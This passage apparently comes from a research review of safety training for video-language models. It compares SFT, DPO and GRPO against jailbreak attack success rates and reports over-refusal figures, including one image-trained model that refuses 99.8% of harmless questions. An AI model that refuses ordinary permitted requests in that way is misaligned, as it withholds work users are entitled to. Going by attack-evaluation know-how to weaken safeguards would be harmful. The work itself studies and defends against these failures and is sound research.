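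To make the synthetic video, the researchers start with the vectors that the vision encoder outputs for a blank video. Keeping the model frozen, they adjust these vectors until the model, asked what the video shows, names a specified harmful activity or product. The vectors then replace a real video during safety training. Each set takes about 20 seconds to make on one graphics card, and no one has to find or film anything dangerous. But when the researchers rephrased the question, Qwen2-VL gave the intended answer only 69.52% of the time.

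| Training of Qwen2-VL-7B | Average attack success | General video ability, MVBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.71% | 63.62 |
| SFT, text only | 8.65% | 61.85 |
| DPO, text only | 8.28% | 62.65 |
| SFT, synthetic video | 0.34% | 62.25 |
| DPO, synthetic video | 3.56% | 62.95 |

SFT was safer than DPO with synthetic video, and the two were nearly equal with text alone. Lu and colleagues recommend DPO because it preserves general ability better, but the evidence for this on video is thin. DPO beat SFT by less than a point on MVBench, and with synthetic video it scored below SFT on the medium and long videos of a second test. DPO's advantage was much clearer on their image model.

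The large gains from text-only training also complicate the claim that text safety doesn't carry over to video. Qwen2-VL already refused most harmful text, so it may have needed only a little training to do the same with video. It may also have started refusing harmless requests, which these tests don't measure. The size of the gain is also uncertain because the paper reports the original model's attack success on generated videos as 20.18% in one table and 64.42% in another.

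Instructing a model can sometimes work as well as training it. In V-DEAL, Zhang and colleagues told models to reason about harmful visual evidence before deciding whether to refuse, which cut attack success on innocent-sounding questions from 48.33% to 0.80%. Liu and colleagues used a simpler safety instruction, which reduced attack success on InternVL2.5-78B by only 17.2%.

Sun and colleagues provide the closest comparison for reinforcement learning. Their method, VideoSafety-R1, starts with SFT and adds one trainable "alarm token" to the video and another to the question, each trained to signal harm. It then uses GRPO to reward the model for correctly labelling the video and question as harmful or safe, and for giving answers that resemble a safe reference answer. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with helpfulness scored from 0 to 5 on safe responses to harmful prompts.

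| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 3.6 | 2.8% |
| SFT on images, VLGuard | 100.0% | 2.0 | 99.8% |
| DPO on images, MM-RLHF | 72.5% | 3.8 | 6.6% |
| DPO on images, SPA-VL | 86.9% | 2.3 | 0.0% |
| SFT and GRPO on video, VideoSafety-R1 | 95.4% | 3.4 | 1.0% |

VideoSafety-R1 has the best balance, but it trained on videos and questions from the same pipeline as the test, while both DPO models trained on still images, so the comparison can't show that GRPO is better than DPO for video. Tests of its separate stages on VideoLLaMA3-2B suggest that reinforcement learning helps safety carry over from video to images. SFT with alarm tokens raised the rate of safe responses on the video test from 18.4% to 83.1%, but reached only 40.3% on MM-SafetyBench's images. The full method reached 89.5% on the video test and 89.2% on MM-SafetyBench.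 The later stages also used much more data, which may account for some of the difference.

Researchers also use DPO in models that classify videos. *Controllable Multi-label Video Safety Detection via Adaptive Tversky Policy Optimization* (2026) describes an earlier safety filter that used DPO after SFT to improve explanations and reduce false alarms.

The design of *VidGuard-R1* (2025), which detects AI-generated videos, could suit safety training better than SafeVid's. It pairs real videos with fake ones and writes an explanation for each. For a real video, the explanation ending in "real" is the chosen response, and the one written for its fake counterpart is rejected. The model has to use the video to pick the right explanation. Developers could do the same with the clip of the grapes and its reversal. The two responses would be "yes, the grapes are gone" and "no, there are grapes in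 it", and the chosen one would be swapped between the clips, so the model would have to use the order of the frames to answer correctly.
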